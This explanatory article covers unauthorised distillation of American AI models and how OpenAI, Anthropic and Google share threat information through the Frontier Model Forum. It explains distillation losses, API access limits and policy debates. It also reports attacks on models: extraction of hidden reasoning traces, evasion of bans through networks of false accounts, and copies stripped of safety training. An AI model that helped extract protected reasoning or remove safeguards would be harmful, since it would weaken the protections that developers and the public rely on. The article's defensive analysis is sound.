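# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to stop Chinese developers copying their AI models

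## What Bloomberg reported and what model copying is

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies that compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect outsiders, especially in China, who use these models' answers to build rival ones. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student acquires the teacher's abilities.

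The account of the exchange comes from unnamed people "familiar with the matter". OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, according to Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a shortened version of the same report. OpenAI also pointed to a memo it had recently sent to the US Congress, which accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

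Retellings often missed that the three companies had not announced the arrangement themselves. Ripper, a writer for the website TensorFeed, told readers that they had. Bloomberg also wrote that US officials put the cost of unauthorised distillation at billions of dollars in annual profit, citing one person who described the officials' findings on condition of anonymity. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* mistakenly reported this as lost revenue. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) credited Bloomberg correctly and added a reaction from Chinese state media, which took the report as a sign of American "anxiety" about China's progress.

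There is better evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' output than that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. These documents are evidence of the practice, but not necessarily that a particular developer broke a particular company's rules.

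### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026, in a statement published as *The AI Security Landscape*. The Forum's members have signed an agreement on sharing information about threats, but much of its public work consists of short papers on safety practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists briefs on testing models for biological risks, on thresholds for safety measures and on the security of AI agents. It dates the brief on distillation, *Adversarial Distillation*, to 23 February 2026, six weeks before the Bloomberg report. That brief describes the practice in general terms, without naming any country or company or mentioning an exchange of information among the members.

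### How distillation works

The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, which credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. A very large model, or a group of models whose predictions are averaged, can be accurate but too slow and expensive to run for many users. Hinton and his colleagues wanted to avoid that expense, and showed that a small model could, by imitating the large one, learn much of what it had learned.

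A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Developers train the model to imitate a text by adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in that text.

Someone who wants to distil a model that they can reach only from outside begins by choosing prompts. These cover the abilities the student should gain, such as programming or mathematics. They send the prompts to the teacher and store each answer beside its prompt, usually discarding the bad answers. Then they train the student to predict the stored answers, token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

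$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training changes the student most where it gave the teacher's tokens a low probability. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced this kind of training, on text written by the teacher, for machine translation. The loss above is the ordinary one for training on any text, and the method differs only in that the teacher wrote the text.

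A developer with full access to the teacher can do something richer. Besides the token that the teacher chose, the developer can read the probability $q$ that the teacher gave to every token $w$ in its vocabulary, and train the student to match all of them:

$$L_{\text{full}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{w} q(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\,\log\frac{q(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{p(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}$$

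The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero only when the student's and teacher's probabilities are identical.

Suppose the prompt is "At sunset the sky turned" and the vocabulary has three words. The teacher happens to write "red". Two students both give "red" a probability of one half but divide the other half differently.

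| | red | orange | green | Loss on the text "red" | Loss on full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| Student A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Student B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Student A's probabilities for the color of a sunset are close to the teacher's, while student B gives green too high a probability. Both students give "red" a probability of 0.5, so on the text "red" both have a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. A loss computed from the teacher's full probabilities would be lower for student A.

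More text makes up for this. If the developer asks the same question a hundred times and gets "red" 60 times, "orange" 30 times and "green" 10 times, the average text loss is 0.92 for student A and 1.20 for student B. The gap of 0.28 matches the one in the last column of the table. According to Kim and Rush's general rule, the text loss, averaged over answers drawn at random from the teacher, equals the loss against the teacher's full probabilities, apart from a constant that does not affect training. A copier who has only text can therefore train the student towards the same goal, but with more noise and more requests. In practice, a copier would spread the requests over many different prompts instead of repeating one. The Frontier Model Forum also says that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and partly on the computing power available for training.

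An experiment by Hinton and colleagues on images of handwritten digits shows how much a model can learn from another model's full probabilities. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected its overall bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits, which reflected how much those digits resembled a 3.

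A model's text can be effective training material for a student model. Kim and Rush found that training a student on the teacher's translations worked better than matching the teacher's word-by-word probabilities for English to German, and about as well for Thai to English. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. However, they owned the teacher and used its probabilities to choose its best translation of each sentence, which an outsider could not do. Translation models from 2016 are also very different from Claude or GPT-6. Still, the result suggests that withholding the probabilities is not enough to protect a model.

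### What a customer can collect

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models, which users can reach only through the company's app or its API (the interface through which other programs send requests and receive answers). *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls distillation black-box when the teacher returns only text, and white-box when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. API customers are normally limited to black-box distillation. *SODA* (2026), another distillation paper, describes this as the practical reality for anyone distilling from GPT-5 or Claude.

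*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) explains that matching a closed model's full probabilities has two requirements. The developer needs the closed model's probability for every possible next token, and both models must split text into tokens in the same way so that their probabilities can be compared over the same list of tokens. The strongest closed models usually meet neither requirement.

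The companies' interfaces differ in whether they return token probabilities, and they change over time. According to a November 2026 copy of OpenAI's API reference, customers can request the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. That would support a partial version of the second loss. However, in a discussion on OpenAI's own forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers reported that some requests to newer models returned probabilities while others failed, and one error message stated that reasoning models do not support them. Anthropic's compatibility service, which lets customers use OpenAI's software with Claude, ignores requests for probabilities and returns the field empty, according to documentation from October 2025. For Google, the only evidence is one user's complaint, in *Missing logprobs support in the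 newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that recent Gemini models had stopped returning probabilities that an older one supplied.

So the copier mostly works with text, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of it. Ishmam and Marino trained small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) to carry out tasks in a web browser. The students first imitated a closed teacher's successful attempts. The teacher then found the first mistake in each of a student's failed attempts and rewrote the steps from there. On the main test, these students beat students trained by other methods, including imitation alone, by about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points. The demonstrations and corrections took roughly 4,900 recorded calls to the teacher. That is a small number, but the task was narrow, and training a good general-purpose model takes far broader material.

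### Why reasoning traces are valuable

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes while it works on a problem. Traces are valuable as training data because, as the first formula shows, the student learns from every token of the teacher's text. If the teacher answers a hard mathematics problem with a single number, the student has only that number to imitate and learns little about how to solve the next problem. A trace of two thousand tokens gives it two thousand targets, arranged as steps that lead to the answer.

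For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum calls traces a prime target for copiers. Companies typically hide the full trace from users, but the Forum reports that copiers try to obtain it.

Written-out reasoning can be useful even when it is not secret. In the web-browsing experiment, the teacher wrote its thoughts, plans and notes openly because the researchers asked it to. These made up about 45,000 of the roughly 64,000 tokens in the corrected training material, while actions, such as clicking a button, made up about 5,200. Ishmam and Marino argue that correcting a wrong click without correcting the reasoning behind it leaves the source of the mistake in place. But they also found that much of what the student failed to predict in the teacher's reasoning was wording. If the student copies that reasoning uncritically, much of its training goes to learning the teacher's style, so longer text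 is not proportionally more useful.

### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Developers often distil models with permission. A company may shrink its own flagship model into a cheaper one that runs faster or fits on a phone. The owner of an open-weight model may publish it under a licence that allows others to train on its outputs. The student's developer can then run the teacher on their own machines and, if both models split text into tokens the same way, use the teacher's full probabilities as well. According to Bloomberg, AI companies also let outside developers distil their models for non-competing products.

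OpenAI has even offered distillation as a service. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets out four steps: refine a prompt until a large model does the task well, save its answers, keep the ones that meet the customer's criteria, and train a smaller OpenAI model on them. The guide reports improvements from as few as 50 to 100 training examples, depending on the task. OpenAI has closed the training platform to new users and is winding it down.

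These are essentially the same steps that a copier takes. The difference is permission, which depends on the terms of use. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, apart from a "Permitted Exception". An older version, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), listed two exceptions. Customers could train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they did not distribute or sell them, and they could fine-tune models that OpenAI provided. Under terms like these, two customers could send identical prompts and receive identical answers, and only one would be in breach. That would depend on what each later trained, and the company normally sees only the requests.

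The companies tend to blur this by speaking of "adversarial distillation" or "distillation attacks". The Frontier Model Forum associates adversarial distillation with "malicious actors" and covert access, and says it "often" involves breaking a developer's terms or licence. That leaves unclear what makes distillation adversarial when no terms are broken. The plainer term "unauthorised distillation" means distillation that the teacher's owner has not permitted, whatever the copier's motives and whether or not the copying is illegal. The Forum concedes that each method it lists also has benign uses, and that this makes detection a significant technical challenge.

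### Chronology

- January 2025: DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and OpenAI and Microsoft looked into whether people linked to DeepSeek had improperly obtained OpenAI's data.
- September 2025: Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services.
- February 2026: OpenAI warned Congress about DeepSeek, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as The Decoder recounts.
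- 23 February 2026: The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on adversarial distillation.
- 6 April 2026: Bloomberg Law carried the report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information.
- April 2026: The White House issued a memo on the distillation of American models.
- July 2026: A bill on antitrust law and cooperation among AI companies came before Congress.
- 8 September 2026: Three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation.
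- 30 September 2026: OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.
- November 2026: OpenAI published a report on its defences against distillation.

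## How the companies exchange information

In March 2025, a year before Bloomberg's report, all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about threats to their models, weaknesses in them and dangerous new abilities. The Forum's accounts of this agreement are the best public evidence of what the companies may exchange, and they describe a narrower exchange than the April headlines suggested.

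### The March 2025 agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share who the attackers might be, what routes they use, and indicators, meaning pieces of evidence that help others recognise the same activity.
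- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Only member firms could take part at that stage. The Forum called the scope narrow and said the purpose was to manage key risks to national security and public safety. It had spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what they could share. It had also tried the idea on a small scale by making sure researchers at the other firms knew when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

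The agreement also limits what a company may do with information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection, and build up indicators and profiles of attackers |
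| Monitoring and detection systems | Improve systems that notice odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests of safety and security |
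| Safe development of models | Change how it trains models for safety, for example by generating data to close a known gap |
| Safety research | Advance research on AI safety |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |

Under these rules, a company that learns about suspicious accounts at a competitor could use the information to look for similar accounts on its own service, but not to win over the competitor's customers or set prices. The brief does not describe how the Forum checks that members follow the rules.

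The May brief also distinguishes sharing from incident reporting. A company reports an incident by sending a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Sharing is voluntary and continuous, and information flows in every direction. The Forum wants to keep the two separate because companies will send fewer warnings if they expect a voluntary warning to trigger a legal duty to report.

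### Where distillation fits

None of the three categories names distillation, and neither do the examples in the 2025 announcement or on the Forum's page about the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*. Whether the agreement covers a case of copying therefore depends on how the copier did it and what harm might follow.

"Threats" is the closest category. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so a developer in Beijing that opens Claude accounts under false names is gaining unauthorised access. The category expressly covers indicators, which would include the account details and network addresses. A technique for making a model reveal its hidden reasoning could count as a vulnerability, since it defeats a protection the company built in.

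The nine permitted uses are a much worse fit for the case of a customer who signs up under their real name, pays the bill and later trains a competing model on the answers. This customer had permission to use the model and broke the terms only by what they did with the output. The company may lose sales to the new competitor, but lost sales are not a risk to public safety, and none of the permitted uses covers protecting revenue. Yet this customer belongs to the group that Bloomberg's sources described. According to Bloomberg Law, the companies are trying to detect distillation that violates their terms of service, which includes more than distillation through unauthorised access.

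An argument made by the Frontier Model Forum would bring more copying within the agreement. In its February 2026 brief on distillation, the Forum warned that malicious actors could reproduce a model's core abilities without its safety measures. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, applied this to cybersecurity in his written testimony to Congress in June. He wrote that a state's hackers could use a distilled model against the United States, and that criminals could use it without any safeguards if the developer released it openly.

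This argument is stronger for copying a model's skill at finding software flaws, which is plausibly a security matter, than for copying its skill at writing advertisements, which is not. A copier who wants a good general-purpose model will collect both kinds of answer, perhaps through the same accounts, so a company's lawyers would have to decide whether the whole campaign counts as a threat. Meserole added in a footnote that clearer official guidance on distillation specifically "would be especially valuable", which suggests that the members had not already agreed on how much they could share.

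### What the members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from 16 February 2026, reports that members have shared information in all three categories. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the shared information to write guidance and assemble test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

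Neither that update, published seven weeks before the Bloomberg report, nor the May brief, published five weeks after it, mentions distillation. The brief calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gives no example. Neither document says how many warnings the members sent or how often recipients acted on them, so outsiders cannot verify the Forum's claim that the exchange works.

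Meserole discussed distillation in more detail before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a lightly edited transcript. When Representative Vince Fong asked the witnesses what influence China would gain if its models spread around the world, Meserole replied that much could be done about the copying of American models, but that the information needed was scattered among many companies. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and he said the Forum's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He added, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it."

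These remarks came two months after Bloomberg announced in a headline that the three companies had united to combat copying. The report itself described sharing information to detect copying, which companies might do by comparing suspicious accounts or describing a pattern in the prompts. To counter copying together, they might agree to ban the same customers, hide more of their models' reasoning or delay a release, but competitors normally have to make these commercial decisions separately. The April report and the June testimony are both consistent with the companies cautiously sharing information about detection without a joint plan to counter copying.

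Meserole had a reason to stress the limits, since he was asking Congress for clearer rules. But he was under oath, and an industry body gains little by understating its achievements. He said he could speak only for the Forum, so some companies may talk to each other directly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the same testimony and goes further, asserting that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. It was written by people who had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject and support a bill that would protect such collaboration, so they too had an interest in showing that little was happening.

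The clearest public sign of an exchange came on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI said it had shared information about an attack on its models with groups like the Forum. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the attack as a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same weakness. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI noticed a low level of activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

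Johnson's account is more specific than anything in the Forum's own updates, but it comes only from OpenAI. It does not say when the information was shared or what the recipients did with it. The case also fits the 2025 agreement unusually well, because a weakness common to several companies' models is clearly a vulnerability, and each company can fix its own model without discussing customers or business plans with the others. The case is therefore weak evidence that the members also exchange information about who is copying them.

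### How cybersecurity organisations share indicators

The Forum's exchange resembles a much older practice in cybersecurity. Hospitals, banks and water companies in the United States belong to information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect reports of attacks from members and pass on warnings, so that one bank can block an attacker who has already tried another. Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre, distributes threat alerts and compiles daily reports from public sources, according to its publication *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*.

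In ordinary cybersecurity, an indicator might be the network address of a computer that controls malicious software, or a digital fingerprint of the software itself. Citing the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Just Security says AI companies could share four kinds of information about distillation: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but working backwards from the hash to a long text is impractical. Two companies can therefore check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. However, with ordinary hashes, changing a single comma in the prompt produces a completely different hash.

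A raw indicator is rarely useful on its own. A fact sheet on sharing information about AI incidents from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes how a report is processed. Staff first decide how urgent it is (triage), then analyse it, add information from other sources (enrichment) and publish the result. A label sets how widely recipients may share it. The September 2026 government advisory on distillation is labelled "TLP:CLEAR", which means it can be shared without restriction. A warning that names a company's customers would need a much stricter label.

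Noise is a constant problem for these centres. Denise Anderson, who heads Health-ISAC, said one benefit of using AI in the centre's work is that it reduces noise. The Forum also gives noise as a reason for keeping its agreement narrow, because a stream of warnings without context or priority takes up recipients' time and may lead them to stop reading.

### Following one indicator from company to company

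An invented case shows what sharing could add. Company A has suspended 300 accounts that its investigators believe belong to one copier. The investigators look for features that the accounts have in common and that another company could search for. They leave out the conversations, which may contain personal data and would show a competitor how people use A's product. After A's lawyers have approved it, the company sends this record through the shared channel:

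| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Category | Threat |
| Network origin | One block of 256 addresses, used from 3 to 14 May |
| Behaviour | New accounts reach their maximum permitted usage within an hour |
| Prompt | Hash of a fixed instruction that opens each request |
| Confidence | High that one group runs the accounts; identity unknown |
| Permitted use | Threat detection, for safety and security only |

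Company B searches its records for the network addresses and finds 2,000 matching accounts. The addresses belong to a service that thousands of people use to keep their browsing private, and only 20 of the accounts are the copier's, though B does not know this yet. If B suspended all 2,000, it would cut off 99 innocent customers for each of the copier's accounts.

B therefore checks which of the 2,000 accounts also sent the fixed instruction by hashing the opening instruction in their requests and comparing the result with the hash from A. Eighteen of the copier's accounts match, but the other two don't because the copier had reworded the instruction. Two innocent customers also match because they copied the instruction from a public tutorial. B now has 20 accounts to examine instead of 2,000, and 90% of them are the copier's. Its analysts notice the tutorial, clear those two customers and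 look more closely at the rest.

They find that the 18 accounts also used a second block of addresses, which A had not seen. B sends that block to A, which finds another 60 accounts it had missed. Each company has learned something it could not have learned from its own records, although neither knows who the copier is. B then decides by itself whether to suspend the 18 accounts. If A and B agreed on a common policy for suspending such accounts, they would be discussing how to counter distillation, which Meserole said the Forum's members had not done.

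Speed matters here because a copier can move to new addresses. In the campaign OpenAI described, the number of suspicious users nearly quadrupled within four days. If company A's lawyers had needed a week to approve the record, company B might have searched for addresses the copier no longer used.

The same work can uncover other kinds of misuse, since fraudsters and hackers also run networks of false accounts. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, favoured sharing threat intelligence for this reason. She wanted measures against distillation to help with other threats as well, so that protecting the companies' commercial position did not divert resources from more important threats.

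### Why a company might hold back

A member can benefit from the others' warnings without sending any of its own, which economists call free-riding. Suppose preparing an indicator costs a company $20,000 in staff time, saves each of the five other members $10,000, and brings the sender information worth $5,000 in return. The group gains $35,000 but the sender loses $15,000, so if every member considers only its own gain, none will send anything.

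Distillation changes this calculation somewhat, because a Chinese model trained on Gemini's answers competes with Claude and ChatGPT as well as with Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore benefit when Google catches the copier. If that benefit is worth more than $15,000 to the company sending the warning, sharing is in its own interest. The group also has only six members, so a company that never contributes is easy to notice. But sharing has disadvantages that the example leaves out. A warning can reveal to companies competing for the sender's customers that its defences failed, or how many accounts it overlooked.

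The Forum acknowledges in the May brief that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or regulatory penalties. In a recent example from cybersecurity, the Department of Homeland Security replaced a council in which companies and officials had discussed threats to essential services. The replacement lacks the liability protections that the old council gave participants. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, its chief security officer, Errol Weiss, pointed to this omission and said that industry leaders had counted on the protections to speak candidly.

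### Who is outside the exchange

The Forum's six members include the three companies in Bloomberg's report, but not every American developer whose models Chinese companies allegedly copy. Just Security notes that the members do not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any startup or smaller company. Yet a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names Grok among the copied models. SpaceXAI may hold evidence about the same copiers that the Forum's members are looking for, but under the 2025 rules it could not take part in the exchange.

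According to the advisory, Chinese developers spread their requests over several model providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries, such as companies that resell access to models, so that no single company sees the whole campaign. Some intermediaries automatically obscure who is making a request. The agencies therefore recommend that American AI companies "establish cross-organization intelligence sharing" and compare activity across all three kinds of business. The Forum already includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run large cloud platforms, but not the specialised resellers. The advisory came five months after the Bloomberg report, and its wording suggests that the agencies considered the existing exchange insufficient.

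The Forum intends to open the exchange to non-members. In February 2026 it planned to try voluntary sharing with outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and to set up further secure channels with governments and others. In May it was still working on including other companies and exploring what it could appropriately share with government. Neither the February document nor the May one names a company or sets a date. Adding companies would make more evidence available, but newcomers would have had less time to build trust, and smaller ones may not have lawyers to spare for reviewing each warning.

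The Forum's exchange is also separate from a body that the same three companies are planning, which would deal with AI safety standards rather than tracing copiers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

### The planned AI information sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a separate government exchange, called the AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan made the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly responsible for it. The centre would share information about AI security threats across essential industries. It could cover distillation, but the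 proposal came from a broader concern about cyberattacks.

The proposal soon raised the question of whether another centre was necessary. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's existing centre, called for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. In June 2026, Meserole similarly advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's, because building on established relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. IT-ISAC and the Forum both run such channels and would have to compete with a new one for members' attention. The argument for a public centre is that someone other than the companies would supervise it. Madhavi Singh, in an essay criticising a private AI security consortium led by Anthropic, welcomed the planned centre because companies could share threat information under Homeland Security's supervision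 and would feel less need for private groups.

Progress on the centre has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were considering several options and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Its status has since become harder to judge because the White House has set up other bodies with overlapping jobs.

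One of these, announced in July 2026, brings AI developers together with operators of services such as hospitals, banks and energy networks. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes the group's purpose as sharing information about software flaws that advanced AI systems find, which is a different problem from copying. In October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, operators of essential services and civil society groups. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) pointed out that CISA, which has long experience of sharing threat information with industry, had no visible part in the task force.

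On 12 November an AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks was then close to expiring.

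## Who supports joint action, who objects, and why

Some of the sharpest American critics of the campaign against distillation still want AI companies to warn each other about fake accounts. They object to measures that might accompany the warnings, such as sanctions that also affect ordinary researchers or new rights for companies over the text their models generate. Chinese officials completely reject the accusations that Chinese developers are copying American models.

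### The companies' case

The companies argue for joint action partly because of how copiers gain access to their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) concludes that "no company can solve this alone". It reports that Chinese developers evade Anthropic's ban by going through resellers who run large networks of false accounts, and that when Anthropic closes one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copier's requests with those of unrelated customers. The traffic came through both Anthropic's own API and cloud platforms.

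The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) says in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026) that cloud platforms may hold evidence of copying that a model's developer never sees. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the requests go to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their prompts or the answers with Anthropic. Amazon also has less reason than Anthropic to look for copying, since it earns money from offering many developers' models, including those of the Chinese companies accused of copying.

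Six weeks before Bloomberg's report, Anthropic said in the February post that it was giving technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms had helped confirm who was behind a campaign. Anthropic did not name the partners or mention the Forum in the post, so some of this may have happened outside the Forum's agreement.

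The commercial argument for joint action is that copiers can undercut the companies that pay for the original research. In a memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Suppose a company spends $600 million on making a model good at programming, and each batch of requests costs $2 to run. If it expects to sell 200 million batches, it must charge $5 for each to break even. A copier that reached the same quality for $60 million could break even on the same sales at $2.30. If customers move to the cheaper model, the first company may be unable to pay for its next round of research.

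But this arithmetic favours any competitor that spends less on research, whether or not it copied anything. Dean Ball of OpenAI made a similar complaint about Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July. Li Yutong (2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* ("Kimi K3 takes off, Moonshot responds to the controversy") that Ball conceded distillation could not explain K3's performance, but objected that open-weight models reduce what leading developers can earn. So American companies would have a commercial reason to oppose cheap Chinese models even if nobody copied anything.

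The companies' other main argument is that copied models may lack the original's safeguards. The owner of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests and often adds separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. A copier can pass on the model's programming ability by collecting its answers about programming, but those answers don't include the filters, which are separate programs. The copier also has no need to collect refusals. The Frontier Model Forum therefore warns that copies can keep strong coding abilities while having learned "little, if any" of the original's safety training.

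Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in his *Written Testimony* (2026) that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against distillation. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because he also recommended using AI to find and repair software flaws, and no hacker can exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use.

Part of the safety argument is about open release rather than copying. Lawyers Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane point out in their Just Security article on antitrust law that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply train away its refusals. This is true even if the model's developer copied nothing. If distillation adds to this danger, it does so mostly by making strong open-weight models available sooner.

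Anthropic also cites distillation in defending US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Some people take the rapid progress of Chinese developers as evidence that the restrictions do not work, but Anthropic says this progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. It adds that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips, so the restrictions also limit copying. CNAS points out that American data centres generate the answers, which leaves Chinese developers' scarce chips free for other work. Both points can be true, because a developer copying a model needs its own chips to train on the answers but not to generate them.

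### Calls for more than warnings

Two days after Bloomberg's report, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, argued that American AI companies would remain vulnerable to Chinese espionage until they could cooperate adequately. It wanted them to borrow from how companies and the government already work together on cybersecurity.

A warning mostly helps the recipient find and close accounts, which may not deter anyone. The copiers presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service, according to *AI Distillation Attacks: The Case for Targeted Government Intervention*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They went ahead because they expected to lose very little compared with the value of what they took. CNAS gives an example of a reseller that plans for bans: CloseAI, which sells access to American models and claims Alibaba,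 Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" beside its ordinary operating expenses.

CNAS would first make the exchange faster and wider through a shared database of hashed prompts. The model is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist material so that each can remove it quickly. "Similar or matching" hashes at different companies would indicate a campaign. To catch reworded prompts, the companies would need a type of hash that is similar for similar texts, but such a hash also reveals more about what a customer wrote.

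CNAS suggests that the Forum could host this database if it admitted more members. These would include xAI, which develops Grok, and American services such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter may know who sent a request when the company that answers it sees only OpenRouter. These services make money from every request, so they have little incentive to look for copiers, but CNAS expects them to cooperate because they depend on access to American models. CNAS also wants the members to jointly fund tests in which friendly hackers attack their platforms, and the government to impose sanctions in stages, starting with the resellers.

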